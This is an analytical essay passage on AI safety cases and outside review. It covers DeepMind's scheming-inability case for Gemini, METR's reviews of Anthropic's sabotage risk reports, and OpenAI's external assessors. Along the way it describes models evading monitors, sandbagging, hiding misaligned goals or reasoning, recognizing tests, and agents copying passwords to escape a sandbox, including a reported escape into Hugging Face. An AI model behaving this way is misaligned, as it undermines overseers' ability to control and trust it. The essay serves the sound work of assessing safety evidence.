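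This result is useful because it identifies whose work to check next, and that conclusion could hold even if the estimates were considerably wrong. A similar analysis would help the coding agent's developer if the same language model had written the tool responses, played the user and graded the transcripts. But sensitivity analysis can vary only what is in the model, so it cannot measure the effect of a premise that nobody thought to include.

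### Reducing reliance on inputs that nobody can check

The developer can make a weaker claim. In the early 1990s, the safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, required its protection software to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim than before. Regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

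The coding agent's developer could similarly claim less, for example by limiting the safety case to sessions of up to an hour, the longest simulated sessions it has compared with real ones. The agent would then have to stop after an hour, because otherwise customers would still run it in conditions that the safety case doesn't cover. Sizewell B's weaker claim was acceptable only because the rest of the plant could compensate for it.

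Independent evidence can reduce the doubt without weakening the claim. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study arguments that support one claim in several ways. Ord and colleagues describe such an argument for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The first part is that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If that is wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without harm. If that is wrong too, the survival of certain dense stars shows that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. All three parts would have to fail for there to be a serious danger.

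People could read real sessions from a small trial of the coding agent. This evidence would not depend on the simulator or the AI grader. The trial could still share an error with the simulation if both used the same few software projects. The developer should list what the trial and the simulation have in common before multiplying the doubt about one by the doubt about the other.

Limiting the deployment reduces the harm if the argument is wrong, and a gradual release can also provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose the developer starts with 5,000 real sessions and will stop at the first severe action. If the simulator is invalid and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no severe action is only 0.7%. After 5,000 clean sessions, Bayes' rule reduces the doubt about the simulator from 5% to

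(0.05 × 0.0067)/(0.05 × 0.0067 + 0.95 × 0.995) ≈ 0.04%,

and the total risk falls from 51 to about 1.4 in a million. This is far more than the developer gained from a hundred times as much simulation.

The result depends on the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000. If the rate with an invalid simulator were 1 in 10,000 instead, 5,000 clean sessions would reduce the doubt only to 3.1%. The result also depends on the early customers being typical and noticing severe actions. Because a gradual release is still an experiment on real customers, the developer should start with those who have tested backups and could recover a deleted database.

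Finally, the developer may be able to make the input checkable. If a fact has been withheld, letting an independent team inspect the evidence can be enough. Britain's nuclear safety principles call for such inspection of software in safety systems. For facts about deployment, the developer can decide before release what to measure and which results would trigger a withdrawal.

If no test can establish a fact, the developer can sometimes redesign the system so that the safety case doesn't depend on it. For example, nobody can currently verify that an agent would never try to send a password to an outside server. But an engineer can check whether the agent's container has any outside connection, and whether the agent could add one. The safety case could then rest on the lack of a connection instead of on what the agent would try to do. This would not protect a customer who needs the agent to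 use outside services, because any permitted connection could also carry the password out.

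## Reviewing a safety case from outside

People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that it is right, and their employer usually wants to release the system. Outside reviewers can correct for this, but only to the extent that the developer lets them see the evidence. Six reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case worked almost entirely from published documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw confidential evidence from Anthropic. In November 2026, four organisations agreed to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards.

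### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. Proving that a model has no such aims is very difficult, so the team argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it had them.

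The argument's conclusion follows if two claims are true. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to know and use relevant facts about itself and its surroundings. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

An analogy with employees supports the high bar for stealth. The argument is that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

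The evidence about Gemini's abilities came from artificial tasks. Five tested stealth, such as whether the model could cover its tracks or phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor missed it. Eleven tested situational awareness. In most of these, the model could finish only by noticing that a configuration file was restricting it and changing the file. According to the safety case, Gemini did worse than humans on the stealth tasks and failed too many of the awareness tasks to count as situationally aware.

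### Do the tasks support the claim?

The six reviewers published their critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in April 2026. Each worked on the review about a day a week for three months, and together they spent about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop.

The reviewers asked whether the tasks represent the ability being tested, whether the model did poorly on them, and whether the result transfers to deployment. For each claim, they judged whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They then rated the support on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

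| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the ability? | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Did the model do poorly on them? | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Does the model lack the ability that matters in deployment? | Weak support | Weak support |

The most informative stealth task required the model to spot an opportunity for subversion, alter the traces and avoid later detection. A model with excellent stealth should have done better at this than Gemini did. Other tasks revealed less, since a model could, for instance, fail a long exercise in strategic rule-breaking because it plans badly. In another task, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which the reviewers count as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

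Nine of the eleven awareness tasks used the same configuration-file trick, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. This can make the evidence much weaker. Suppose a model without situational awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as a model with it, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Eleven independent failures would raise the probability that the model lacks awareness to 99%, while three would raise it only to 77%.

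A model might also fail these tasks because it uses tools badly, or because it noticed the restriction and chose not to act, which would be a form of sandbagging. Each awareness task took place in a single session, but a deployed model may have a memory, or receive instructions that reveal what it failed to discover in the test.

The reviewers gave no numerical ratings, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tasks overlap. More careful arithmetic would also not settle the main disputes, which were about what the tasks measure and whether the results transfer. The reviewers did not estimate confidence in the top-level claim either, because in Assurance 2.0 that step comes after the defeaters are resolved.

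This restraint is reasonable, since the factor of 1.5 above is invented and any other figure would be nearly as hard to defend. But a decision-maker cannot tell from "weak support" whether the remaining risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for their own understanding but did not find its outputs directly useful.

### The case against the case

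The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The companies' ordinary controls failed to stop these mistakes, even though nobody was hiding them.

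The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample than Knight Capital's loss. DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital lost less than half the threshold. DeepMind might reject both examples, because another of its papers reserves the term "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity.

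The reviewers raised separate objections and also wrote three counter-cases. These are structured arguments that the safety case does not establish its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause harm.

The counter-case on testing combines the problems with the tasks and the well-known difficulty of showing, from observed behaviour alone, that the probability of failure is around 1 in a billion. If severe harm has to be that unlikely, DeepMind's argument would have failed even with better tasks.

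Another counter-case is that DeepMind assumed people would oversee the model at least as well as they oversee employees, but did not specify who would review its work or who could shut it down. A model can produce more code than people can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. The remaining counter-case is that DeepMind relied only on tests of the finished model, whereas aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about how the product was developed and how the organisation manages safety.

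The reviewers found some routes to harm that require neither stealth nor awareness. In one, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with excessive permissions and an open internet connection, and the agent copies passwords and sets itself up outside the sandbox. Three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

The scope of DeepMind's claim was also unclear. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The paper did not say whether the system included tools and long-term memory. It also extended the conclusion to immediate successors within four months, but the argument depends on models lacking abilities that a developer builds when it improves their planning and awareness.

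It is unclear whether DeepMind ever used the case to decide on a release. Gemini's model card cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, but if the paper was a research demonstration, DeepMind did not have to include a hazard log or numerical risk targets. The weak inference from the tasks to deployment matters either way, because the paper draws a conclusion about deployment.

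DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review is a first response to the safety case and contains no reply from DeepMind. A reply might have answered some objections. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

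METR had that closer contact when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. In them, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to contribute significantly to a later catastrophe by taking misaligned actions on their own.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and data samples from the alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that the company knew of no reason to distrust the model's written reasoning.

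If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to leave out its bad intentions. Anthropic first said that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. Such interviews can expose deliberate misstatements, but they are less useful for catching honest mistakes, because an employee may share them.

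Anthropic gave METR estimates of the increase in effective training compute from earlier models to Opus 4. These estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but METR could not directly verify their accuracy.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a misaligned goal, might be simple enough to do without written reasoning. If so, the alignment tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.

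The disagreement was larger in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It objected that models can probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and that Anthropic had not investigated in depth how this affected the results. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

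METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

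Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. Readers could not have learned this from the public report alone. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments.

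Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. It was sensible to use this real-world evidence, but a reviewer advising on whether to release the model would not have had it.

These reviews improved the reports. METR's draft of the 2025 review listed 23 issues and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. Outside review can also be quick. The first draft of the 2026 review took two weeks, compared with three months for the review of DeepMind's case.

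The survey problem came up again in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines another Anthropic report. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It also said that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Outside review is still optional for much of this work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

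### OpenAI's four assessors

By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from isolated research to internal use, and again before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines in which OpenAI called safety cases a "north star" cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment.

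On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length:

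| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
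| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, especially during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use is especially valuable because it concerns what models did in real work. It does not require inferring deployment behavior from artificial tasks, an inference that was very weak in DeepMind's safety case. However, it depends on monitors that could have missed an attempt.

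Of the access terms that Mowshowitz quotes, only Transluce's explicitly include documentation for OpenAI's safety cases. In a possible second assessment in early 2027, Transluce would also see how test results inform release decisions. Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator to be checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, but none of the first four assessments examines this at OpenAI.

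In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", but critics say the agreements with them fall well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

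### What access makes possible

A reviewer's access determines which mistakes they can find. Suppose the coding agent's true rate of severe actions is 1 in 100,000. A simulation of 300,000 sessions then has a 5% chance of containing no severe actions. But if the developer runs ten such simulations and reports only the best, the chance that at least one contains no severe actions rises to 40%. A reviewer who receives only that run can read every transcript and find nothing wrong. To discover the other nine, the reviewer needs complete records or a conversation with someone who knows about them.

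OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but someone with bad news may not want the company told first. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

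Mother Jones concludes that a company with so much control has not commissioned a truly independent investigation. That criticism is fair if the investigation is meant to give a general verdict on OpenAI's safety, but less so if it is meant to answer a limited technical question. If METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run, it can still find failures that OpenAI missed.

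More access also brings more material than people can read. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. An outside review that relies on AI agents can therefore have the same weakness as the AI-graded evidence it is supposed to check.

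### Redaction and the company's word

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as training methods that would help competitors or details that would help attackers. When a developer withholds evidence, the DeepMind reviewers recommend that it disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Readers then know which conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

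In practice, arrangements vary widely. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In October 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish only a broad summary of an earlier pilot review at OpenAI. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

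| Review | Company's control over publication | What reviewers could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic checked the text for confidential information and changed nothing | Whether redactions in Anthropic's report were justified and affected the conclusions |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it entirely | Whether the review contained redactions, and that it was under way |
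| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so people could have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed publication of the review. Undisclosed redactions are harder to detect, because a summary missing an important finding can look complete.

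Apollo's agreement also uses attestation, a formal statement by OpenAI that something is true. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

An attestation is more credible when it goes against the company's interests. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. OpenAI would have a reason to deny this, so its confirmation would be credible. If OpenAI instead attests that the monitor was never off, readers have only its word. Even an honest attestation can be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure may have been. The right to report a refusal to attest is a useful safeguard, but a refusal does not show whether the employee was right.

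In its reviews of Anthropic, METR tries to indicate where a conclusion depends on confidential evidence. A reviewer of the coding agent's case could do this for each premise, saying whether the support came from the reviewer's own test, company records or the company's word. If the developer's word is the only evidence that it ran no other simulations, a favourable review provides no independent reason to believe that claim.
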